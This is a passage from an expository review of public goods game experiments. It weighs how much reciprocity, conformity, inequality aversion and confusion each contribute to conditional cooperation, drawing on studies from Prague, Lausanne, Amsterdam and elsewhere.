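The experiment took place in Prague in May and June 2018. Of the 192 students, about 72 percent were studying economics or business. A technical fault lost some of one student's answers, which left 191. They played in groups of four with 10 tokens each, and every token in the pool paid 0.75 to each member. If Ann gives g and the other three give m on average,

payoff = 10 − 0.25g + 2.25m.

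Giving a token costs a player 0.25 tokens, compared with 0.6 in Zurich. Katuščák and Miklánek chose a high return on contributions because they wanted many conditional cooperators to study, but it also makes every generous motive easier to act on. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player matches the others if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.25, compared with 0.6 in Zurich. An altruist who puts a constant weight on others' earnings gives everything if she values another player's token at more than a ninth of her own. The shares below therefore come from a game in which giving costs little.

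Students first chose unconditional contributions, which averaged 6.13 tokens. They then filled in the four tables, each with eleven lines numbered 0 to 10. Suppose Ann is filling in line 8.

The first version repeats the Zurich design. In it, 8 is the average that her groupmates chose in the opening task, so every motive can affect her choice.

In the second version, her groupmates contribute whatever three randomly chosen people outside the group gave in the opening task. Ben still puts in his tokens, but he didn't choose the amount, so Ann owes him nothing. She can still learn from the 8 what three real people thought appropriate to give.

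In the third version, as in the method described earlier, a computer draws each groupmate's contribution, with every whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely. A conformist therefore has no one's choice to follow, but Ann still ends up ahead of three real people if she gives less than 8.

In the last version, the computer again draws the groupmates' contributions, but the number on Ann's line is the average of three other, unrelated random draws. Her groupmates will give 5 on average whether the line shows 0 or 10. If Ann understands this, she should write the same amount on every line, whatever she cares about.

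At the end, a chip drawn in public determined which of the five tasks counted for pay. If the chosen task was one of the tables, one member of each group contributed according to her table and the rest according to the rule for that version. Each of the 24 possible orders of the tables was given to eight students.

During the opening task, participants did not know that their choices would feed into the later tables. Katuščák and Miklánek admit that withholding this falls in a grey area of what economists count as deception, but it removed a selfish reason to give. In Zurich, a selfish student who gave an extra token to prompt the fourth player to give more could recover only a small part of its net cost. With the Prague return of 0.75 per token, he would have recovered the full net cost of 0.25 if the fourth player matched the rise in the average exactly, since 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25.

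### The subtraction

The students' average schedules were close to straight lines, so one slope per version describes them well.

| Source of the groupmates' contributions | What can still make the schedule rise | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own choices | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Choices of people outside the group | Conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.492 | 56.0% |
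| A computer | Inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| A computer, with an unrelated number on each line | Residual factors | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Each drop in the slope measures the motive that the step removed:

- Reciprocity: 0.495 − 0.492, which is 0.002 before rounding, or 0.5 percent of the original slope.
- Conformity: 0.492 − 0.440 = 0.052, or 10.5 percent.
- Inequality aversion: 0.440 − 0.322 = 0.118, or 23.8 percent.
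- Residual factors: the remaining 0.322, or 65.2 percent.

The remaining effect is surprisingly large. Students gave an average of 2.1 tokens when a meaningless number on the line was 0, and 5.3 when it was 10. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this to confusion and to anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their choice even when it is irrelevant. They did not try to separate the two.

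The standard errors on these shares are 5 to 7 percentage points. Reciprocity could therefore account for up to a tenth of the slope, and conformity for between zero and a fifth. The shares for inequality aversion and the residue are both clearly above zero.

There was a little conformity, but only when the average was high. Up to an average of 3, students responded to the computer's draws just as they did to human choices. Above that they responded less to the computer's draws, and at an average of 10 they gave about half a token less than they did in response to human choices.

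The share of conditional cooperators, classified by Thöni and Volk's rules, follows much the same pattern. Only the last drop, from 52.9 to 40.8 percent, is statistically significant. At that step the share who gave a fixed positive amount rose from 7.3 to 17.3 percent, and the share of free riders from 15.2 to 19.4 percent. Both groups have flat schedules, as one would expect from people who noticed that the number was meaningless.

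Katuščák and Miklánek found a larger role for reciprocity, at 8.3 percent of the slope, when they looked only at the 110 students who were conditional cooperators in the first version. They distrust this figure because the restricted sample includes students who stopped being conditional cooperators but leaves out those who became so. When outsiders' choices replaced those of the groupmates, 96 of the 110 were still conditional cooperators. The other 14 look like reciprocators, but 11 students who had not been conditional cooperators became so at the same step, as one would expect if some people simply fill in a table differently the second time.

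### Clearer instructions

Students who had just filled in three similar tables might not have noticed that the fourth was different. If that explained the large residue, the 48 students who saw the unrelated numbers first should have given flat schedules, but their slope was 0.473, higher than in the full sample. They might still have assumed that the numbers described their groupmates.

In September 2020, Katuščák and Miklánek recruited 120 new students. Half of them completed only the version with groupmates' own choices, and the other half completed only the version with unrelated numbers. In the new instructions, the researchers attributed the contributions to "Computer X" and the numbers on the lines to "Computer Y", and stated that the two were unrelated. Each student took a three-question quiz on the conditional task, and the experimenter explained any wrong answers.

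The slope was 0.475 with real choices and 0.282 with unrelated numbers, so 59 percent of it remained. Among students who had answered all three questions correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, so 45 percent remained. Even in this group, 12 of the 41 students who saw unrelated numbers still counted as conditional cooperators.

The 45 percent figure comes from comparing two self-selected groups. Four fifths of the students got a perfect score on the quiz in the ordinary version and about two thirds did in the other, so the latter group may already have been more careful. Still, better understanding raised the response to real contributions and lowered the response to meaningless ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conditional cooperation is only error.

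Some students may have guessed that the experimenter wanted to see a rising schedule. Katuščák and Miklánek use an estimate of how much such guesses change behavior in other experiments, and calculate that these guesses could explain at most 0.072 of the original 0.322.

The 2020 experiment supports a smaller residue, but because it reran only the first and last versions, it can't show how the rest splits between fairness, conformity and reciprocity. The only evidence on that split comes from the original 191 students.

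### What the subtraction assumes

The shares are meaningful only if the motives' effects add up, so that removing conformity lowers the slope by the same amount whether or not inequality aversion is also present. Katuščák and Miklánek state this assumption.

Suppose that in the quadratic model from earlier, Ann has a personal standard with strength 0.4. Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion and the number printed on the line each pull her toward the others' average with strength 0.1. Her slope is the share of the total pull that points toward the others' average, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which is almost exactly the slope the Prague students showed. Removing the pulls in the Prague order lowers the slope to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, then to 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, then to 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. Subtracting attributes 14 percent of the original slope to reciprocity, 19 to conformity, 27 to inequality aversion and 40 to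 the residue, although all four pulls are equally strong. In this model, the later the experimenter removes a motive, the larger its share.

We can also use the same model to work out how strong each pull must be to produce the four measured slopes. If we treat the average Prague student as a single person, reciprocity's share is about 1 percent, conformity's 19, inequality aversion's 32 and the residue's 48. The ranking matches that of the published percentages, but conformity's share is nearly twice as large and the residue is below half. Other models would give other numbers, so the published percentages are better read as a ranking than as measurements.

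The result for reciprocity is more robust. A motive could in principle raise giving on every line without changing the slope, but the students gave an average of 3.9 tokens per line whether their groupmates or outsiders had made the choices. Removing the groupmates' intentions therefore changed neither the slope nor the average amount given.

Someone who learns that strangers were generous may feel like being generous to whoever happens to be there, which researchers call generalised reciprocity. This motive would still operate in the second version of the experiment but not in the third, so Katuščák and Miklánek count it as conformity. They say they have no easy way to tell the two apart in an anonymous laboratory. The tenth they attribute to conformity is too high to the extent that it includes generalised reciprocity.

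I think it is more likely too low.

The experiment counts giving as conformity only if it depends on other people's real choices. Suppose Ann puts in as much as the others put in. When a computer sets the others' contributions at 8, she gives 8, and the subtraction attributes her giving to inequality aversion. If she is less attentive and copies whatever number she sees, she also gives 8 when the number is unrelated to the others' contributions, and her giving is counted in the residue. In both cases she is matching the others, or trying to, but she counts as a conformist only if she stops once she hears that no person chose the amount.

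The computer version can't separate inequality aversion from a norm of matching others' contributions, because the gap in payoffs still equals the gap in contributions. If people believe they ought to match what others contribute, however the amount was determined, part of the quarter attributed to inequality aversion is due to that norm. Testing this requires measuring the norm itself.

### Another group's example

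Another way to isolate conformity is to keep real people's behaviour but remove its effect on payoffs. Bardsley and Sausgruber did this in an experiment with 156 people in Amsterdam in January 2002, which they describe in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*. Participants played in groups of six with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.5. Half of them also saw what a second group had contributed to its own separate pool, which did not affect their earnings.

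Each person faced 13 situations. One was the real game. In the other twelve, the experimenters supplied the contributions on the screen. Participants knew this but not which situation was real, and only the real one counted for pay, so they had reason to take each one seriously. The method let Bardsley and Sausgruber show any combination of contributions without lying to anyone. In four situations the participant decided last in the group, after seeing one of these combinations:

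| | Other group gave little | Other group gave a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own group gave little | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Own group gave a lot | 3.97 | 4.83 |

The entries are average contributions. People gave 1.79 tokens more on average when their own group was generous and 0.59 more when the other group was, a third as much. The other group can influence people only by example. If example works equally strongly within their own group, a third of that group's influence is conformity and the remaining two thirds is something else, which the experimenters call reciprocity. Their 2005 article, *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, also reports a figure of roughly one third.

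That seems to contradict Prague, where reciprocity came out near zero. But Bardsley and Sausgruber had no version in which a computer set the own group's contributions, so the two thirds they attribute to reciprocity also includes any inequality aversion. Without the residue, the Prague slope is 0.173, of which 30 percent is conformity and 70 percent is inequality aversion and reciprocity together. The estimates of conformity from the two experiments therefore nearly agree, though the rest is classified differently. Some of the agreement may be luck, since participants drawn to any number on the screen would have followed both groups, and Bardsley and Sausgruber had no way to subtract their effect.

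Katuščák and Miklánek think that one third is too low an estimate of conformity's share. In the situations on the screen, Ann's groupmates had already seen the other group's contributions. If they give a lot after seeing others give little, she may suppose that they had a good reason and follow them more closely than the outsiders. Bardsley and Sausgruber go further and allow that all of the effect might be conformity, because people tend to imitate those who resemble them, and group membership was the only resemblance anyone could see.

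Bardsley and Sausgruber's experiment also helps with a weakness in the Prague design. Because the table shows only an average, Katuščák and Miklánek must assume that nothing else about the others' contributions matters. Bardsley and Sausgruber showed people two sets of groupmates with the same mean and median contribution. One set gave 5, 10, 9, 5 and 9 tokens, and the other gave 10, 0, 9, 10 and 9. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences who matched the lowest contributor would give 5 in the first case and, unless she was extremely averse to being ahead, nothing in the second. Participants who saw only their own group gave 4.03 and 3.87, which was not a significant difference. If people dislike unequal payoffs, they seem to compare themselves with the group's average more than with each member.

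Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011), in *Unravelling conditional cooperation*, studied reciprocity, inequality aversion and anchoring, but not conformity. They report that among people who cooperate conditionally, inequality aversion matters most, reciprocity matters less, and anchoring is marginal. Katuščák and Miklánek interpret the same experiment as showing anchoring and inequality aversion of about equal size and little reciprocity. Part of the difference may come from looking only at conditional cooperators, which also raised the share of reciprocity in the Prague experiment. The 2011 experiment is weak evidence for either interpretation, because its payoffs were not linear and far fewer people than usual cooperated conditionally, perhaps because the game was hard to follow.

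### A partner against a group

Romano and Balliet (2017), in *Reciprocity Outperforms Conformity to Promote Cooperation*, directly tested reciprocity against conformity in three online studies with 704, 701 and 699 Americans. Participants first did an exercise about surviving a crash on the moon, meant to make them feel like a team with five others. Each then played a prisoner's dilemma with an outsider, Person B. Both players had 100 lottery tickets, and every ticket given to the other player doubled in value. Before deciding, participants saw how each of their five teammates had treated Person B, and how Person B had treated each teammate. The researchers had fixed these records in advance, so that the teammates and Person B were each either consistently generous or consistently stingy.

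In the first study, participants gave these average numbers of tickets:

| | Teammates stingy to Person B | Teammates generous to Person B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person B generous | 34.6 | 69.8 |
| Person B stingy | 24.6 | 13.4 |

When the two motives conflict, people follow their partner's behaviour more than their team's. In the first study, they gave 34.6 tickets to a generous partner whom their team had treated badly, and 13.4 to a stingy partner whom their team had treated well. The corresponding figures were 31.4 and 23.6 in the second study, and 32.5 and 26.6 in the third. Pooled over the three studies, the difference is about a third of a standard deviation, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly two thirds.

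The table also shows that the effects of these motives can't simply be added together. Having generous teammates raised giving by 35 tickets when Person B was generous but lowered it by 11 when Person B was stingy. A partner who keeps everything after receiving generous gifts looks worse than one who keeps everything among stingy people, so the team's behaviour is both a norm to follow and evidence about how kind the partner is.

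In the second study, some participants did not see Person B's record. They expected to receive 53.5 tickets and gave 55.0 when their teammates were generous, and expected 21.6 and gave 22.3 when their teammates were stingy. Much of this apparent conformity is prediction, because people used their teammates' behaviour to guess what Person B would do and gave about as much as they expected to get.

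Romano and Balliet also argue that people conform partly to protect their reputation, because participants who said they cared what the team thought of them followed the team more. However, they asked about this after participants had decided. In the third study, they varied whether teammates could see the choice and found no detectable difference, which also counts against Bernheim's idea that conformity needs an audience.

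Reciprocity has a broader meaning in Romano and Balliet's study than in the Prague experiment. If Ann gives g tickets and expects Person B to give h, she expects to end up with 100 − g + 2h and Person B with 100 − h + 2g, so her lead would be 3 × (h − g). If she only wants equal payoffs, she gives as many tickets as she expects Person B to give, just as she would if she wanted to reciprocate. Romano and Balliet show that the partner's behaviour influences giving more than the team's example does, but leave open whether people are returning kindness or seeking equal payoffs.

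Real reciprocity may also be stronger in their prisoner's dilemma. Ann gives to one person with a known record, so she can reward or punish that person alone. In a public goods game, a token she gives to thank Ben benefits everyone else equally, including any free rider. The groupmates in Prague also gained from their own generosity. When three of them each put in one more token, each got back 2.25 and came out 1.25 ahead, even if Ann gave nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives away a ticket gets nothing for it unless the other player gives something back, so there is a sacrifice to repay.

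## Are conditional cooperators confused? Games against computers

When the Prague experimenters printed a meaningless number on each line of the table, students still gave more as the number rose, and this response made up the largest part of the schedule. Some researchers think most conditional cooperation is like this and comes from what economists call confusion. In their view, the typical player wants to earn as much as possible and gives because he has not worked out that giving costs him money.

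Even a careful player can mistake the public goods game for the kind of joint project, common outside the laboratory, that pays off only if enough people join in. That player will think it sensible to give when others give. A player with no theory of the game may take the others' contributions as a hint about what to do. Both will fill in schedules that have them give more when others give more, without caring what anyone else earns. And because nobody can give less than zero, a selfish player's mistakes always add money to the pool and so look like generosity.

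The confusion hypothesis also explains why giving declines. Fischbacher and Gächter traced the decline to people who lower their expectations of one another and want to give a little less than others do. Confused players would instead give less because they notice over several rounds that they take home more when they put in less.

### Paying people by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion as causes of cooperation. In his experiment, 120 students played ten rounds in groups of five, which he reshuffled after each round. A token earned one cent if its owner kept it, and half a cent for each of the five players if it went into the pool.

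Forty students received their earnings in the usual way. Another forty received a payment based on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but the group could no longer gain from cooperation because the total payment was fixed. Andreoni therefore attributed whatever these students gave to confusion. The last forty saw their rank but received ordinary earnings, which let him check whether the ranking alone changed behaviour.

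In Andreoni's experiment, students gave 44 percent of their tokens in the ordinary game, 23 percent when they could see their rank, and 13 percent when rank determined their pay. Counting people instead of tokens, Andreoni attributed 43 percent of cooperation to kindness and 33 percent to confusion, and left the rest open. The drop in giving when students saw their rank could reflect either kindness or confusion, since a ranking might make people competitive or clear up a misunderstanding.

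In the paper that drew attention to confusion, confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperation in the first round but 14 percent in the tenth. Kindness grew as confusion shrank, then fell after the sixth round. Andreoni attributed the late decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

### Groupmates who cannot benefit

Ranking people changes what they are competing for, so it does more than remove kindness as a motive. Replacing the other players with computers removes kindness without changing the payoffs. Houser and Kurzban did this in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002) and found that confusion accounted for 54 percent of contributions. In *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (2005), Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler criticise its design because people playing with computers saw the computers' contributions before choosing, while people playing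 with humans saw the other players' contributions afterwards.

Ferraro and Vossler's own design removes this difference. They recruited 160 students at Georgia State University for a 25-round game in groups of four, with a return of 0.5 per token. Half played with one another. Each of the other 80 had a "twin" among the first 80 and played with three computers that repeated, round by round, what the twin's groupmates had done. Both twins therefore saw the same history, but only the one playing with people could help anyone by giving. The experimenters put a sealed envelope containing the computers' moves in front of each player, who could open it at the end to see that the moves had been fixed in advance.

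Students who played with people gave 32.5 percent of their tokens, and those who played with computers gave 16.8 percent. The ratio implies that confusion accounted for 52 percent of contributions. Afterwards, 30 percent answered incorrectly when asked which choice would earn a selfish player the most.

Cotten and colleagues also showed that confusion can easily look like altruism. They repeated an experiment that measures altruism by varying how much a contribution is worth to other players. The standard model implied that people who played with people would give up 5 cents to raise someone else's earnings by a dollar, and that people who played with computers would give up 4 cents. People are unlikely to feel altruism toward a program, so the model was probably measuring something else in the second group.

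None of this evidence uses contribution schedules, the usual measure of conditional cooperation. *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Ferraro and Vossler, 2010) found that confused players use the behaviour of others as a cue. When 40 people filled in the contribution table with computer groupmates, about half gave more as the computers gave more. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) did the same with 72 people and again found the usual types of player in roughly the usual proportions. People who misunderstood how to earn the most gave more, and passing the standard quiz did not guarantee understanding. *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (Burton-Chellew, 2016) concluded that it is more useful to study when and where people cooperate than to sort them into cooperators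 and non-cooperators.

These samples were small, and nobody in them filled in the table for both human and computer groupmates. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne do both, using the Zurich game. They told participants that the computers would choose at random, and before playing with computers each participant had to click a button to confirm that they were grouped only with the computer.

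| | Human groupmates | Computer groupmates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, share of tokens | 34% | 30% |

Contributions to computers were 89 percent as large as contributions to people. For 64 participants, every line was already filled in with a zero, and they had to change the zeros to give. When playing with computers, 45 of them gave this way.

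Only 7 percent of participants gave conditionally to people and nothing to computers, as someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should. This is a low estimate of how many participants treat people differently from computers, because giving a computer one token on one line of the table is enough to fail the test. Among those who gave to people, 24 percent filled in both tables identically, so about three quarters made some distinction. But the average difference was small, which makes it hard to read a rising schedule as proof of a concern for fairness.

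The Lausanne result also affects how to divide up the Prague schedule. The residue in Prague was about two thirds, well short of the 89 percent in Lausanne. The two experiments used different returns, but the numbers in their tables also meant different things. In Prague, the number was unrelated to what groupmates gave, so a student who wrongly believed that matching others would earn her more had no reason to follow it. The same student would follow the number in Lausanne, because it was the computers' actual contribution. If many people make this mistake, some of the quarter of the schedule that the Prague experimenters attributed to inequality aversion is really confusion, because both would disappear when the number stopped reflecting what groupmates gave.

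### Learning from payoffs

Confused players might come to give less through payoff-based learning, which means repeating what earned more and dropping what earned less. In the running game, Ann earns 20 − 0.6g + 1.2m when she gives g and the other three give m on average. Suppose she does not know this formula and sees only what she earns. She gives 10 while the others average 8, and earns 23.6. The others keep averaging 8, and she earns 26.6 when she tries 5 in the next round and 29.6 when she then tries zero. She has found the selfish strategy without thinking about the other players.

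It only works if the others hold still. Suppose that when Ann cuts her contribution from 10 to 5, the others happen to drop from 8 to 5. She now earns 23, which is less than the 23.6 she started with, and she may conclude that cutting back was a mistake. Her own choice can move her payoff by at most 12 tokens, while the others' choices can move it by 24. So she controls a third of the range, a share that Burton-Chellew and West call her influence. With a return of r per token and n players,

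influence = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r × (n − 1)).

In a group of twelve with the same return of 0.4, her influence falls to 12 percent. In a group of three with a return of 0.8, it is 11 percent, because giving costs her little and the others' gifts are worth a lot to her. Learners' contributions should therefore fall fastest in small groups with low returns.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this on 216 people in Oxford who did not know they were in a public goods game. Participants put coins into a "black box" that gave some back according to a formula with a chance component, which was in fact the other players' contributions. With an influence of 43 percent, inputs fell from 46 to 15 percent of the coins over 16 rounds. With an influence of 11 or 12 percent, participants were still putting in just over half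 their coins at the end, so on average they had learned nothing.

Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 ordinary public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 players. On average, people began by giving 49 percent of their tokens and gave 2.4 percentage points less each round. Giving fell faster where players had more influence. It also fell faster when players could see their groupmates' earnings, and influence then had a smaller effect, as expected if people learn from others' results as well as their own. Fair-minded players who understood the game should learn nothing new from seeing these earnings, because they could work them out from the contributions.

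According to Burton-Chellew and West, fair-minded players should behave the same way whatever the group size and the return. The gap between two players' payoffs always equals the gap between their contributions, so the speed at which contributions decline should depend only on who is in the group. But the cost of closing that gap falls as the return rises. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, raising the return from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the minimum β for matching others from 0.6 to 0.2, which turns many free riders into matchers. The conformist described earlier, with k = 0.2, gives 3 tokens less than the others at a return of 0.4 and only 1 less at 0.8. Both models therefore predict a slower decline at higher returns, just as the learning hypothesis does. Burton-Chellew and West assume that the mix of types does not change with the return, because otherwise the idea of stable types would mean little.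 But a person with a stable β can still switch from free riding to matching when giving costs less.

Fairness and conformity have more trouble explaining the effect of group size, since neither the bar nor the conformist's gap depends on it. An altruist would respond to group size, because a token helps more people in a larger group, and Burton-Chellew and West also fitted models in which players are more patient when contributions do more good. None of these predicted the decline nearly as well as influence did. Their data are averages over whole experiments, so they cannot show that the individuals with the most to learn were the ones who cut back.

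Their strongest evidence of confusion comes from ten games in which each token returned more than 1 to its giver. Giving everything was best for both the player and the group, so selfish, altruistic and fair-minded people should all have done it. The 255 players began by giving about 66 percent of their tokens. A few may have been spiteful, but most of the shortfall is hard to explain except as error.

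### Separating payoffs from other people's choices

In most repeated experiments, players learn after each round both what the others gave and what they earned, so a decline in giving could be a response to either. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) gave different groups different feedback. Their 616 participants, again in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with the standard return of 0.4.

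| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in giving per round, percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

The most informative comparison is between players who saw only the others' contributions and players who also saw their own payoffs. Anyone who knows what the group gave can work out her own payoff, so showing it gives no new information to a player who understands the game. Yet giving fell 1.5 points faster per round when payoffs were shown, so players who weren't shown them apparently did not work them out.

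Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that information about others had a negligible effect, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. Giving fell almost twice as fast among players who saw the others' contributions as among players who saw nothing. The 0.9-point difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 21 groups, and the margin of error runs from a decline 2.2 points faster among players who saw contributions to one about half a point slower. An experiment this size could easily miss a belief-driven decline half as strong as the decline from payoff-based learning, or stronger.

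Everyone played one round with computers before the nine rounds and another after them. In the first, 82 percent of players gave something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the tokens. In the second, the average was between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the feedback players had received, and it fell most among those who had seen their payoffs. If the nine rounds had only taught people to distrust their groupmates, they would have had no reason to give less when playing with computers.

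At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should let her contribution depend on what others give. The right answer is no, which 25 percent chose, while 53 percent said yes and 19 percent said sometimes. When participants were asked about their own motives with human groupmates, 54 percent said they wanted as much money as possible, 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 percent wanted to help the group even at their own expense, and 6 percent wanted to beat the others.

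Researchers who stress confusion disagree about whether it fades, and Ferraro and Vossler say it doesn't. Giving to computers fell over their 25 rounds, but mainly because players followed the computers' contributions downward, and players still gave 10 percent of their tokens in the last round. Ferraro and Vossler argue that confused players herd, responding more to what others give than to what they themselves earn. The weak effect of social information in Lausanne is as hard to reconcile with this herding as with fair-minded conditional cooperation.

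There is also evidence that learning alone cannot explain the decline in contributions. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber also had people play with limited information, and found that simple learning does not generate the dynamics usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and Gächter cite the recovery in contributions after Andreoni's 1988 restart as further evidence against pure learning. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Trento seminar abstract, attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. That is possible, but it would mean the players had learned rather little during the decline.

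### What people might be doing when they give to a computer

A participant might suspect that somebody collects the computers' winnings, perhaps another participant or the experimenter's budget. Burton-Chellew and Guérin told people that their choice would not affect other participants' earnings, but a suspicious person may not believe it. The Prague experimenters avoided the problem by keeping all the groupmates human, and a large amount of conditional cooperation still remained, so doubts about who gets the money cannot explain all of it.

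People may also treat computers somewhat like people. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, players cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected 16 percent more often against a roulette wheel. The experimenters had told them nothing about how the computer worked, so players could imagine that it learned from their choices. In Lausanne, participants knew that the computers chose at random, which weakens the objection.

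The most interesting reply accepts that giving to a computer is a mistake, but attributes it to habit rather than a miscalculation of how to earn the most. People spend their lives in groups where those who take a share are expected to chip in, and they may apply this rule in a laboratory without asking whether it makes sense there. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data support this. Of the 153 people who correctly answered that the best contribution does not depend on others, 75 had given tokens to the computers a few minutes earlier, after nine rounds of practice. Some may have seen the answer only when they read the question. If they already knew it, about half of the people who understood the payoffs gave anyway.

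Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin answer that if a habit misfires with computers, it may equally misfire with anonymous strangers whom one will never meet again, and then the laboratory does not measure what people want in either case. They are right about the laboratory, but the habit would still be a real form of conditional cooperation, and it would matter a great deal wherever people face the situations that formed it. Whether to call it confusion depends on whether the question is what people understood or why they gave.

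### Explaining the game better

If confusion drives giving, people who understand the game should stop giving. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) explained to about half of their 93 students in Munich why giving nothing maximises one's own income whatever the others do. They also explained that the group earns most if everyone gives everything, and that a player who gives more than the others ends up with less than they do.

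Among students who had read this, 67 percent were conditional cooperators, against 60 percent of those with standard instructions. In ten rounds of ordinary play they gave 7.5 tokens on average and the others gave 9.1, but the difference was not significant. The sample was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 3.4 tokens, so confusion could account for a fifth or even a third of giving without the experiment detecting it. It is also unclear how much the extra paragraph taught students, since those who read it did not do significantly better on the control questions. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that people would stop giving just because someone told them the answer.

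Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants and did not let them start until they had answered every quiz question correctly. Participants then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two. Wang and colleagues think that people who still gave to computers were mostly following social norms, and conclude that choices in these games reveal motives.

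Two letters disputed this within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) note that only 2.5 to 4 percent of these participants failed Wang and colleagues' own test of understanding. But 74 percent in one of the two experiments failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. Wang and colleagues told people that the others had put in 30 tokens and asked how much to give to earn the most, which takes a calculation with one unknown. The older question was whether the best contribution depends on the others at all, which requires a grasp of the whole game. Strømland and colleagues add that a person could pass the newer test while believing that her choice influences what the others do in the same round.

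They also cite an earlier study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants wrongly answered a question much like Wang and colleagues', although they too had passed a quiz. In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell what the training changed. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

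That is good advice for designing experiments, but it does not settle how to interpret existing ones. Asking participants whether they understood will not settle it either. In one experiment in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent said they had not fully understood the task, but people who have misunderstood a game usually don't know it.

One of Cotten and colleagues tried a clearer version of the game in a classroom. The instructions told 25 students that they were being asked for voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. All but three named the selfish strategy before playing. The class gave about 50 percent of its tokens at first and 40 percent in the tenth round, a much slower decline than usual. There was no control group, and words like "public good" may encourage generosity. But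 if confusion produced most giving, a class with so little of it should not have kept giving 40 percent.

### Forests and student fees

Outside the laboratory, people usually know what their contributions achieve. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) asked 679 members of 49 Ethiopian forest groups how they would respond to another person's contributions. About a third were conditional cooperators, though the share varied widely between groups. Groups with a larger share had more healthy young trees per hectare, the researchers' measure of how well a group looked after its forest. Conditional cooperators also gave up more of their time to patrol the forest for illegal use, which benefits everyone else.

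If rising schedules were only misreadings of the instructions, they should not predict the state of a forest. But this is a correlation, and the forest could be shaping the schedules if living in a well-run group teaches people that cooperation pays. A person who copies others out of habit would also fill in a rising schedule and join the patrols, so the result is much stronger evidence against random error than against the everyday rule of copying others.

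Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-Social Behavior*, studied a decision that is hard to misunderstand. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich choose whether to pay a few francs into two funds, one for students in financial difficulty and one for foreign students. Frey and Meier told some of them that 64 percent of students had contributed in the past and others that 46 percent had. Both figures were true, since they came from different periods. About 77 percent of the first group then paid into at least one fund, compared with about 75 percent of the second.

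An 18-point difference in what students heard thus moved their giving by roughly two points, and the effect was statistically significant only after Frey and Meier accounted for each student's past behaviour. It came mainly from students who had sometimes paid and sometimes not, since those who always or never paid had already made up their minds. The laboratory schedules rise far more steeply. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the students had years of experience with the funds and could only say yes or no. But it also fits the suspicion that people give more conditionally when they have to fill in a table with 21 lines, each for a different number, than they do without one.

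## Measuring the norm that people conform to

The Prague estimate puts conformity at about a tenth of conditional cooperation, but it leaves out people who think they ought to match the rest of their group's contributions, however those came about. To find them, researchers have to measure what people think they ought to do.

Researchers cannot infer the norm from people's choices alone. In the conformity formula with k = 0.2, Ann gives three tokens less than the norm. If she gives 7, her norm must be 10, and if she gives 2, it must be 5, so some norm fits whatever she gives. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018) warn in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* that almost any behaviour can be explained as norm-driven in this way, which makes the explanation useless. It becomes useful once researchers measure the norm separately from the behaviour.

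### What makes a rule a social norm

The best-known account of social norms is in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 book, *The Grammar of Society*. She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most people in their reference network follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to follow it. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. A person's reference network is the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them in that situation.

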